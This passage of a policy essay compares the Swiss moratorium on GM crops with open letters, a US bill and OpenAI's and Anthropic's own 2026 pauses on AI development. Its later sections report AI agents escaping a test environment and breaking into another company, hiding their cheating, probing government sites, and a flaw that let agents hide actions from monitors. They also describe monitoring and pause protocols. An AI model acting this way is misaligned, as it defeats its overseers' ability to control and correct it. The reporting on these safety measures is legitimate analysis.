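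Three quarters of those who voted yes gave opposition to gene technology as their main reason, but many of them only wanted to wait until researchers understood its effects better. About a third saw no use for GM crops because they thought conventional varieties tasted better and were healthier. Menzi also reports that 68% of voters believed the vote was about a general ban on GM products. So Parliament could not easily tell whether the public wanted to wait for more research or ban GM crops permanently.

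Opponents called the moratorium dishonest in campaign material archived by Swissvotes, a database of Swiss national votes. They argued that the sponsors wanted a permanent ban and had settled first for ten years and then for five because of political reality. They predicted that after five years the sponsors would still say that genetic engineering did not belong in nature.

### What the research programme found

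In December 2005 the government asked the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) to study the benefits and risks of GM plants under Swiss conditions. This led to National Research Programme 59 (NFP 59, from its German initials). The SNSF's implementation plan, *Benefits and Risks of the Deliberate Release of Genetically Modified Plants*, noted that many voters on both sides wanted more knowledge before politicians decided in 2009 or 2010 whether to end, extend or modify the moratorium.

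The timetable made this difficult. The SNSF planned to start field experiments in spring 2008 and finish the programme in spring or summer 2011, about half a year after the moratorium was due to expire. Only an interim report, planned for autumn 2009, would be ready in time for the decision. The programme needed more than a year to choose its projects and another four to carry them out, which was too long for a five-year moratorium.

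The programme began with 12 million francs and ran 30 projects, according to its final report, NFP 59's *Nutzen und Risiken der Freisetzung gentechnisch veränderter Pflanzen* (2012). Nineteen dealt with plant biotechnology and the environment, and most of the others with economics, law and public attitudes. The researchers also reviewed more than 1,000 studies from around the world. They ran no health experiments, because there was not enough time for long-term studies and they saw no reason to expect the Swiss to react differently from people elsewhere.

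The largest experiments tested GM wheat in fields at Zürich-Reckenholz and Pully. Researchers measured its effects on insects, soil microbes, root fungi and neighbouring plants. On 13 June 2008 vandals attacked the Zürich field and destroyed a whole year of results in several projects. Vandals also struck twice at Pully, with less damage. The organisers responded with round-the-clock guards, cameras, motion detectors and a double fence, and the programme received another 3 million francs to protect the trials. For every franc that the wheat teams spent on research, they and the authorities spent another 1.26 francs on other things:

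- 0.78 francs on protection from vandals
- 0.31 francs on keeping the wheat from spreading
- 0.17 francs on official supervision.

No project found an environmental risk caused by genetic engineering itself. The GM wheat differed from some conventional varieties, but in many traits the differences were smaller than those among conventional varieties. Field trials elsewhere had revealed some harms, such as pests that became resistant and weeds that spread after farmers overused herbicide. NFP 59 concluded that bad farming causes the same problems with conventional crops.

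The economic case for GM crops was weak. Farmers would save some money on pests and diseases, but would spend about as much extra on seed and on keeping GM and other crops apart. According to the programme, GM and non-GM farming could coexist in Switzerland if Parliament passed better rules. Only 20–30% of consumers would buy GM food, although 70–80% wanted to be able to choose.

These results are fairly good evidence about the safety of the crops studied. A few seasons with one experimental wheat that nobody planned to sell are weaker evidence about future crops, and the programme recommended long-term monitoring of health effects. According to TagesWoche's *GM plants represent low risk say scientists*, the Working Group on Gene Technology, a critical organisation, complained that the final report played down the risks and exaggerated the benefits. The report did sometimes go beyond its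 evidence, for example when it argued that Swiss agriculture could meet its environmental and economic goals only if nobody ruled out any new technology in advance, which is largely a political judgement.

### Five extensions

The government proposed extending the moratorium by three years without waiting for even the interim report from NFP 59. It opened a consultation in December 2008 (Federal Council, *Extension of moratorium “For GMO-free agriculture”*, 2008) and formally proposed the extension on 1 July 2009, to gain time to develop "scientific principles" (Federal Council, *GMO-free agriculture*, 2009). The interim report, *Nutzen und Risiken der Freisetzung gentechnisch veränderter Pflanzen* (2009), is dated 16 November.

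| Extension | New expiry date | Reason or occasion |
|---|---|---|
| First, March 2010 | November 2013 | Wait for the final results of NFP 59 |
| Second, before November 2013 | 2017 | Part of the debate on farm policy for 2014–2017 |
| Third, before the end of 2017 | End of 2021 | Write rules to protect GM-free farming and consumer choice, and define zones for GM crops |
| Fourth, March 2022 | End of 2025 | Settle how the two kinds of farming can coexist, and prepare rules for new breeding methods |
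| Fifth, June 2025 | End of 2030 | Avoid a legal gap while the government prepares a law on new breeding methods |

NFP 59 published its results in 2012, so waiting for them was no longer a reason to extend the moratorium. Parliament already had a motion for another extension before it, and scientists were divided on the question too, as Hänggi (2012) reported in *Die Wissenschaft hat gesprochen* ("Science has spoken"). After that, the usual reason for an extension was that the rules for growing GM crops were not ready. In June 2016 the government proposed to confine GM crops to specific areas, according to the environment office (BAFU's *Legal bases and requirements*). But in 2021 the lower house was still asking for a report on coexistence and on liability for contamination (AgroPages' *National Council must report on coexistence and liability*), although NFP 59 had made detailed proposals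 for coexistence in 2012.

The moratorium probably contributed to this delay. NFP 59's legal experts pointed out that the existing coexistence rules were untested because nobody was allowed to grow the crops. There were also no farmers waiting to plant GM seed and pressing officials to finish the new rules.

More recently, the debate has turned to gene-editing methods such as CRISPR, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. Swiss law treats the resulting plants as genetically modified, so the moratorium covers them. In 2021 the lower house rejected proposals to exempt them, but in March 2022 Parliament told the government to propose, by mid-2024, a way of authorising them according to risk (ETH Board's *Gene Technology Act*). The plants would also have to offer farmers, consumers and the environment some advantage over conventional ones (ISAAA's *Swiss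 Parliament Eases Restriction for Gene Editing*, 2022).

The government announced a special law in September 2024 and planned to send it to Parliament in early 2026, according to Swissinfo. A parliamentary committee therefore wanted to extend the moratorium by only two years, but the government asked for five, and both houses agreed. The lower house voted 153–42 in favour, and nobody in the upper house voted against, Swissinfo reports.

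### Why the expiry date did not end the moratorium

The 2005 amendment set an end date for the moratorium but did not specify what researchers should find out or which rules officials should write by then. Parliament could extend the moratorium whatever the researchers found. Each time the date approached, politicians could therefore ask again whether they wanted GM crops at all, and cite any unfinished work as a reason to wait.

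If Parliament did nothing, the moratorium would lapse and companies could apply for licences. Although this favoured GM crops in theory, it probably made extensions easier to pass, because letting the moratorium lapse without proper coexistence rules looked reckless. Politicians avoided that risk by voting for more time, and few people had much to lose by waiting.

Extending the moratorium in short steps was also legally easier. NFP 59 advised that Parliament could extend it briefly to finish the rules, but that a long-term moratorium would require a change to the constitution, which needs another popular vote. Parliament has instead used ordinary laws to pass five short extensions, which total 20 years.

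An exit condition might have helped. For example, the amendment could have required the moratorium to end for any crop in which the programme found no special risk, as soon as coexistence rules were in force. The EU countries that suspended approvals in 1999 set a condition of this kind, and their moratorium did end. The Swiss Parliament could still have overridden such a condition, but it would have had to explain why it disagreed with the findings. With only an expiry date, it just had to say that it needed more time.

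Other legislatures will probably also renew a moratorium if most voters support it, waiting has few drawbacks, and the law sets only an expiry date. But an expiry date does make politicians revisit the subject. In Switzerland, the debates over extension gave supporters of gene editing regular chances to ask for separate rules, and in 2022 they partly succeeded.

### Effects on research and farming

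Opponents of the moratorium had feared that it would harm Swiss science, even though it exempted research. Some scientists expected it to undermine university teaching and deter young people from careers in plant biotechnology, according to the SNSF. By 2012, Swiss researchers and companies were running most of their GM field trials abroad because trials in Switzerland were so expensive. NFP 59 expected publicly funded trials there to stop altogether unless the rules and funding changed.

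It is hard to say how much of this was due to the moratorium. The high costs came mainly from vandals and from the conditions attached to permits. The wheat teams thought some of these conditions did nothing for safety, such as having to harvest by hand and burn the crop from the strip around the field in a waste incinerator. Syngenta, a Swiss seed and pesticide company, moved its plant biotechnology research to the United States in 2004, before the vote. The German company BASF announced a similar move in 2012, so Switzerland was not the only country to lose this kind of research.

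The moratorium may have harmed research indirectly, since a company has little reason to develop a crop for farmers who cannot grow it. But it also led the government to commission NFP 59, which paid for field trials that might not have happened otherwise. The government later backed a protected trial site at Zürich-Reckenholz, which would spare individual projects much of the cost of security.

Farmers seem to have lost little so far. The GM crops available in 2012 would have brought them only modest savings, and the Swiss Farmers Association told TagesWoche that it saw no reason to give up the competitive advantage of GM-free produce. Farmers would also have struggled to find buyers. The two big supermarket chains, Coop and Migros, have chosen not to sell conventional GM food, according to Buhl in *EU lockert Gentechnik-Regeln*.

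This could change as better crops appear. According to NFP 59, GM sugar beet and potatoes then being developed abroad could clearly benefit Swiss farmers, and GM apple trees might need less spraying against disease. Coop and Migros now belong to an association that wants the government to allow CRISPR plants.

### Public preference or a permanent ban

Supporters of the extensions can argue that Parliament has done what the public wants. Around the time of the fourth extension, a survey found that 79% of people supported extending the moratorium and 73% rejected GM crops. The campaign site Ohne Gentechnik reports these figures in *Switzerland extends moratorium also for new genetic engineering*, but the survey came from a platform financed by Syngenta and Bayer, which presumably wanted a different result. If people object to GM crops for reasons other than safety, NFP 59 could not have changed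 their minds, and politicians were entitled to give their objections weight.

Critics think the moratorium has become a ban without anyone openly deciding on one. In an upper-house debate about separating gene editing from older methods, Andrea Gmür-Schönenberger called the situation "a complete innovation blockade", according to Wild beim Wild's *Extension of the moratorium on genetic engineering*. The opponents of 2005 were largely right about what would happen after five years, but they expected the pressure to extend the moratorium to come from its sponsors. Instead, Parliament, which had rejected the moratorium, has extended it by large majorities.

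The extensions probably reflect public opinion, but the stated reason for them has mostly been a need for more time. If most Swiss people do not want GM crops even when scientists find them safe, Parliament could propose a permanent ban and let voters decide. That would make it clear that more research was unlikely to change the outcome. But a ban in the constitution would be harder to reverse if better crops came along.

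Swiss voters may soon vote on stricter rules. In April 2026, EU governments approved a law that treats plants with minor genetic edits much like conventional ones. Schuller (2026), in *Gentech*, reports that both sides of the Swiss debate have responded with calls for action. The EU law will apply after a two-year transition, and food from such plants could then reach Swiss supermarkets without a label.

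Opponents of GM crops had already submitted a new popular initiative in February, with more than 133,000 signatures by their own count (Marjanović (2026), in *New initiative wants to ban genetically modified meat*). It would require a risk assessment before anyone grows GM plants outdoors or sells GM food, and make labels compulsory. In effect, each product would face a permanent stage gate, even if Parliament finally let the moratorium expire in 2030.

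## Open letters and bills that call for a halt to AI development

People who want to halt AI development have mostly had to write open letters, which bind nobody, whereas Swiss voters could write their moratorium on GM crops into the constitution. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months, but none did. Two more prominent letters followed, and in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would make a halt compulsory.

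### Who would stop what, and for how long

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who should act | AI laboratories, or governments if the laboratories do not act quickly | Nobody in particular | The US government | Every AI developer in the US, if the bill becomes law |
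| What would stop | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Nothing for now | Superintelligence, and for a time all development of advanced models |
| For how long | At least six months | No fixed period | Not applicable | Superintelligence permanently, the rest for no fixed period |
| What would end it | Nothing stated beyond the six months | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not applicable | For advanced models, a fully staffed new department with safety rules |

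The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) used GPT-4 as its threshold, which OpenAI had released eight days before the letter's date. It called for a "public and verifiable" pause by all the key companies. If they could not arrange one quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Systems that followed the protocols were to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Members of the Cambridge review board had spoken of a similar standard in 1976, and it would have been just as hard to meet for AI. The letter did not say whether training could resume if the protocols were unfinished after six months.

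The *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, concerns AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the statement calls for a prohibition on developing such systems until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and under control, and until the public strongly supports it.

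Supporters disagree about whether this proposal is a ban or a moratorium. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that it called for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had published its own warning about AI, called it a moratorium. Its exit conditions make it a moratorium on paper, but nobody is responsible for deciding when the consensus is broad enough or the support strong enough. By SRM360's test, a moratorium with conditions this vague is a ban in practice.

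The condition about public support is unusual because, unlike the official reasons for extending the Swiss moratorium, it would openly let people reject the technology even if scientists thought it was safe.

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that employees of the leading laboratories were asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324 by early August. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. The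 one-sentence letter would not by itself halt AI development. It asks for the tools to carry out a triggered pause but does not specify what would set one off.

The Sanders–Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, goes furthest. It would permanently ban superintelligence and impose a moratorium on other advanced AI, followed by a stage gate. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the moratorium covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4 took about twice that many operations, so the bill would cover almost every new model from the leading companies. During the moratorium, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any not already released.

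Afterwards, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The company would have to submit its plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

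### What followed the 2023 letter

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented on the letter when Fortune (2023) reported on it. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he presented this as OpenAI's existing plan and complained that the letter lacked technical detail. Elon Musk signed the letter, then announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

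The letter had more effect on politicians. In April 2023, a group of Members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act replied with an open letter. They shared some of FLI's concerns but found parts of its letter alarmist, and they asked the leaders of the EU and the United States to convene a global summit on AI. This is the clearest traceable effect of the 2023 FLI letter, because the politicians said they were responding to it.

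Open letters may also have given legislators something to cite years later. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a U.S. Senate bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would stop new construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, connects the bill with a call for a pause and with the 2025 Statement.

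Many other events followed the 2023 letter but can't all be credited to it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, and Altman testified before the US Senate. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October, and the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety in November. But when the letter appeared, ChatGPT had been public for four months and had millions of users, and the EU had been working on its AI Act since 2021. The letter probably made it easier for officials to discuss extreme risks without sounding foolish, and it may have brought some of these events forward. Rapid progress in AI would have attracted government attention anyway, though nobody can say how much later.

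### Why the six-month pause would have been hard to carry out

Nobody outside the companies could have checked whether they were complying. Biologists who broke the 1974 halt would have revealed it by publishing, but an AI company can train a model for months without telling anyone. Altman's answer illustrates the problem, because a laboratory that has stopped for safety reasons looks the same from outside as one that is between training runs.

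The threshold was also unclear. The letter referred to systems "more powerful than GPT-4", while the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) referred to models "larger than GPT-4". A larger model is not necessarily more powerful, because better methods can make a smaller model more capable. A company cannot be sure how powerful a model will be until it has trained it, and it could not have compared its model's size with GPT-4's because OpenAI had kept that secret. A limit on computing operations, like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, is easier to apply because engineers can calculate the total in advance. A moratorium on data centres would be even easier to check because building sites are visible from outside.

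Critics also complained that there was no agreed work for the six months. This is a little unfair, because the letter called for shared safety protocols. It also called for developers to work with policymakers on new regulators, a system for tracking large amounts of computing power, liability rules, ways to label AI-generated material, and public funding for safety research. But unlike the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA research, FLI's letter named no body to organise this work and set no date for a meeting.

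Six months would have been far too short for most of that list. The Swiss research programme on GM plants took more than a year just to choose its projects, and the US government took 38 months to replace its pause on virus research with a policy. If companies had stopped in March 2023, they would probably have had at best a draft of the protocols by September.

Some people who signed the letter feared that humans would lose control of AI, while others were more concerned about propaganda or jobs. The letter raised all of these worries in one paragraph. No pause, however long, could have satisfied everyone, because a protocol that stops a model from escaping human control does nothing for people who lose their jobs to it. The letter's first footnote cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. Those researchers publicly rejected the letter,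 arguing that it distracted people from harms that companies were already causing.

A related objection is that dramatic warnings help AI companies by making their products seem more powerful than they are. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that some critics regard "doomerism" as another form of hype and would rather focus on AI's effects on ordinary people. This objection was more persuasive in 2023, before the Hugging Face break-in made it hard to argue that companies are only pretending to have trouble controlling their systems.

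### What an open letter is for

Defenders of these letters reply that the objections judge a letter as if it were a regulation, when its purpose is to change what is politically possible, and that others can work out the details once there is support for acting. The introduction to the 2025 Statement described its aim as creating "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

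A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. A senator who privately worries about AI may keep quiet for fear of looking eccentric. If she sees that Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from both parties have signed the same statement, she risks less by speaking. Opinion polls can help in the same way. A comment on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) quotes a survey in which 64% of people thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

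If this is the aim, vague wording is partly an advantage. The Center for AI Safety described the signatories of the 2025 Statement as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. FLI's website now gives their number as 134,015, compared with 31,810 for the 2023 letter. Many would presumably not have signed if the text had specified a computing threshold or named a regulator. But a politician who wants to act on the Statement will find very little in it about what to do.

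The 1974 letter functioned as a rule, largely because its signatories would otherwise have been doing the experiments. Most signatories of FLI's letters could not stop any AI training themselves. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" included people who could, but they asked for much less. An employee who thinks their company should slow down has to consider what its rivals will do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does worse by holding back alone even though both would gain by holding back together.

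The 2023 letter demanded a verifiable pause when nobody had a way to verify one, so a request for verification tools is a sensible response. If the government and the companies now develop them, a later call for a halt will be more realistic. thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that slowing down will require cooperation between companies and eventually between governments, and that without groundwork laid in advance, they will be unable to coordinate or will have to use much worse methods. However, companies may go on racing while they wait for the tools, and cite the letter requesting them as proof that they take the problem seriously.

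OpenAI's statements show how slowly a company's position can change. The 2023 letter quoted its view that "at some point" independent review might be important before training future systems, and replied, "That point is now." More than three years later, when OpenAI supported "Pacing the Frontier", it wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Altman did say after the break-in that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. But it was the break-in that had shaken him, and it would be hard to show that any letter had affected him as much.

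The political defence of open letters also has a weakness, because it can excuse almost any letter. If a letter succeeds whenever people talk about it, nobody has to say what would count as failure. A letter could avoid this problem by including a request small enough for somebody to grant, such as asking a named agency to report by a certain date on ways of checking large training runs.

### The case for stopping altogether

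Supporters of a full halt think that slowing down would not solve the problem. "You don't just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes," Sanders said of racing towards a cliff, in a release that the Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. If the problem is what companies are building, companies that slow down will still build it later. The extra time helps only if someone can use it to make the system safe, or at least to recognise the danger before it is too late.

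Sanders and Casar doubt that the companies can do either. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says that industry leaders publicly admit they do not fully understand their technology. It also says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases in which their AI broke into other companies' systems, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach. Developers who are slow to notice when today's models escape may not notice in time when a much more capable one does.

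They also distrust voluntary promises. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, and Sanders's office claims that none has taken meaningful steps to honour this. That was too sweeping, since Altman had already said the July breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training. But OpenAI itself decided when to stop and restart. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Casar telling reporters that letting companies set rules according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Drug companies, for example, cannot decide for themselves that a trial is safe enough to begin.

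*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, quotes two supporters of the bill who work at AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out either very well or very badly, and that nobody should take such a gamble. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the current path. Many experts would put the chance of human extinction nearer to 10%, but even that is far more than a regulator would accept from any other product.

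This argument is stronger than it may look, because it also weakens the case for scheduled pauses. If no known test can show whether a superintelligent system is safe, reviewers will catch almost none of its flaws, so a pause of three months or three years will achieve almost nothing, however great the possible harm. It would then make more sense to wait until someone has invented a good test, which is roughly what the 2025 Statement demands.

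But researchers may need advanced models to invent the test. The biologists at Asilomar faced the same problem with the experiments they had deferred. The 2023 letter allowed for this because its proposed pause did not cover existing systems, and it called on researchers to concentrate on making those systems safer. Under the bill, as The Standard describes it, nobody could modify or fine-tune a covered system during the moratorium. A company might therefore be unable to correct a dangerous fault in a model already in use, and safety researchers would lose one of their main experimental methods. An exemption for safety work would fix this, though someone would have to stop companies from labelling ordinary development as safety work.

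### The bill as a rule

Courts would have to apply a bill, so its wording has to do more than start a conversation. Sanders and Casar have already changed the definition of superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* once. On 3 September, it included systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Some lawyers could have argued that existing models already met this definition. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill three weeks later, a system had to exceed human performance across most domains or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. That definition is narrower, but people will still disagree about which domains count and how to compare a model with a human.

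Roll Call reports that Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "precursor" characteristics, such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan, citing the sponsors' summary, describes a system's ability to modify its own functions only as a warning sign the department should watch for. According to Axios, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating, so a ban on any system that can deceive humans might cover models companies have already built.

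The exit condition is the bill's greatest weakness. The moratorium would start at once and end only when the new department was fully staffed and had set its rules. Few agencies are fully staffed, and this one would not exist when the moratorium began. If a later Congress refused to fund the department, the moratorium would continue with nobody able to end it, much as federal funding for research on in vitro fertilisation stayed blocked after 1980. A president who disliked the moratorium might instead quickly appoint people to write weak rules. The sponsors could reduce both risks by letting an existing agency approve models under interim rules until the department was ready.

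Opponents more often object that a halt in one country would let rivals catch up. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the government to seek such an agreement, and Sanders pointed to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. Some people who want stricter controls also have doubts. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

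When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, the Associated Press gave it little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats then won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence. The Standard reports that she wanted these measures at the top of her party's agenda from the first day. Both versions of the bill were still in committee, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. President Trump, whose executive order on AI rules out compulsory licences for new models, could still veto it.

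## OpenAI's and Anthropic's own stops in 2026

The Sanders–Casar bill would let a government department decide when advanced AI development may resume. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly made such decisions themselves. They halted training runs, tests and a product release, usually after AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) had exceeded their authorised limits.

Most of these stops were triggered pauses, in which a dangerous test result or an incident halts a defined part of the work while developers fix the cause. Unlike a scheduled pause, a triggered pause has almost no effect on the work unless something goes wrong. However, somebody has to notice the trigger and be able to act on it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, and they found no stop in about 80% of them, though some reports may have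 left out a stop that did happen. When someone was in a position to stop an agent but did not, they usually lacked the technical means.

### A plan from 2023

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a triggered pause for the whole industry. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
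2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the result and stop similar work too.
4. The developer contains the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The developers would also restrict access to similar models already on the market and stop publishing related research, so that others could not quickly build the same thing. Alaga and Schuett consider the trigger one of the main differences from a general moratorium, such as the one the Future of Life Institute had requested that spring.

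They describe four ways to organise the scheme. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement to pause. They could all hire the same auditor and promise to stop if any of their models failed its tests. Or a law could require both the tests and the pause. Without a contract or a law, nobody could enforce a pause, and an agreement between competitors to stop work might violate antitrust law.

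The paper does not set a danger threshold, which would stop harmless work if it were too low and might miss a dangerous model if it were too high. It also does not specify how alike two models must be to count as similar. These are large gaps, but in a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% agreed with the basic idea that laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

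Anthropic had made a promise much like the second step. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable, it pledged to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. A new version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

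The change is understandable because the laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma, but it makes the pledge weakest when the race is closest and companies are most tempted to cut corners. The third step of the 2023 plan was meant to solve this problem by having rivals stop together.

### What the companies stopped

Developers train a large model in stages. In pretraining, it learns from a huge amount of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Most of OpenAI's stops affected reinforcement learning, while Anthropic's longest one affected pretraining.

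| Stop | Trigger | Scope | Length | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, halt announced on 18 August | Agents acted outside their authorised limits | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Secure the research systems and extend monitoring |
| OpenAI, large training run | The same incident, and signs that a new model had critical cyber capabilities | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
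| OpenAI, September pause | An agent acted outside its authorised limits | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | OpenAI is "confident" that it has additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests | A public release planned for October | Indefinite | OpenAI's decision |
| Anthropic, summer stops | Models acted outside their authorised limits | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Anthropic's decision |
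| Anthropic, next model | None | Pretraining | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic is satisfied with its safety and security |

After the July incident, OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work separately to decide whether that work could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the two-week halt that followed as time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring.

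A second trigger came on 7 August, when OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI restricted work on Astra further. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

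These stops were narrower than some headlines implied. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, from its policy newsletter, stressed that the company had not paused all research, training or products. The company was still holding back some smaller experiments when its *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the large run had restarted.

OpenAI also built small triggered pauses into its daily work. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible default because the work stops if reviewers are slow or undecided. The monitoring takes a fair amount of computing power, about a fifth as much as the work being monitored.

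The Wall Street Journal made public the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported on 28 September. Anthropic disclosed its summer stops in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Anthropic's pretraining delay was different because nothing had gone wrong. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in an essay that also introduced the 14-day wait before a new model helps build its successors. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). According to Global News, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, though that number is hard to interpret without knowing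 how serious the issues were.

Anthropic has in effect put a stage gate before its own training run, with itself as the review panel, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wants to slow down for a difficult period. Under the policy of February 2026, Anthropic probably had no duty to delay, since by his account the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It chose to delay anyway, which is encouraging, but it could choose differently next time.

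### How OpenAI's September pause ended

OpenAI paused training again less than a month after restarting its large run. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) quotes its promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and in how OpenAI had set up its own services. OpenAI fixed these, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed training on 1 October, after a pause of 11 days by OpenAI's count, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

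The work was relevant to the trigger because the agents tested the same barriers that had failed. It also had an unexpected benefit outside the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the exercise uncovered a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program whose developers have since released corrected versions.

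OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier. Until then, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in force. By that point, a review could hardly have influenced the restart.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, had also reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. On 22 October they reported several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI had resumed training three weeks before the report, so it evidently did not make their confirmation a condition of restarting.

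### Where the computing power went

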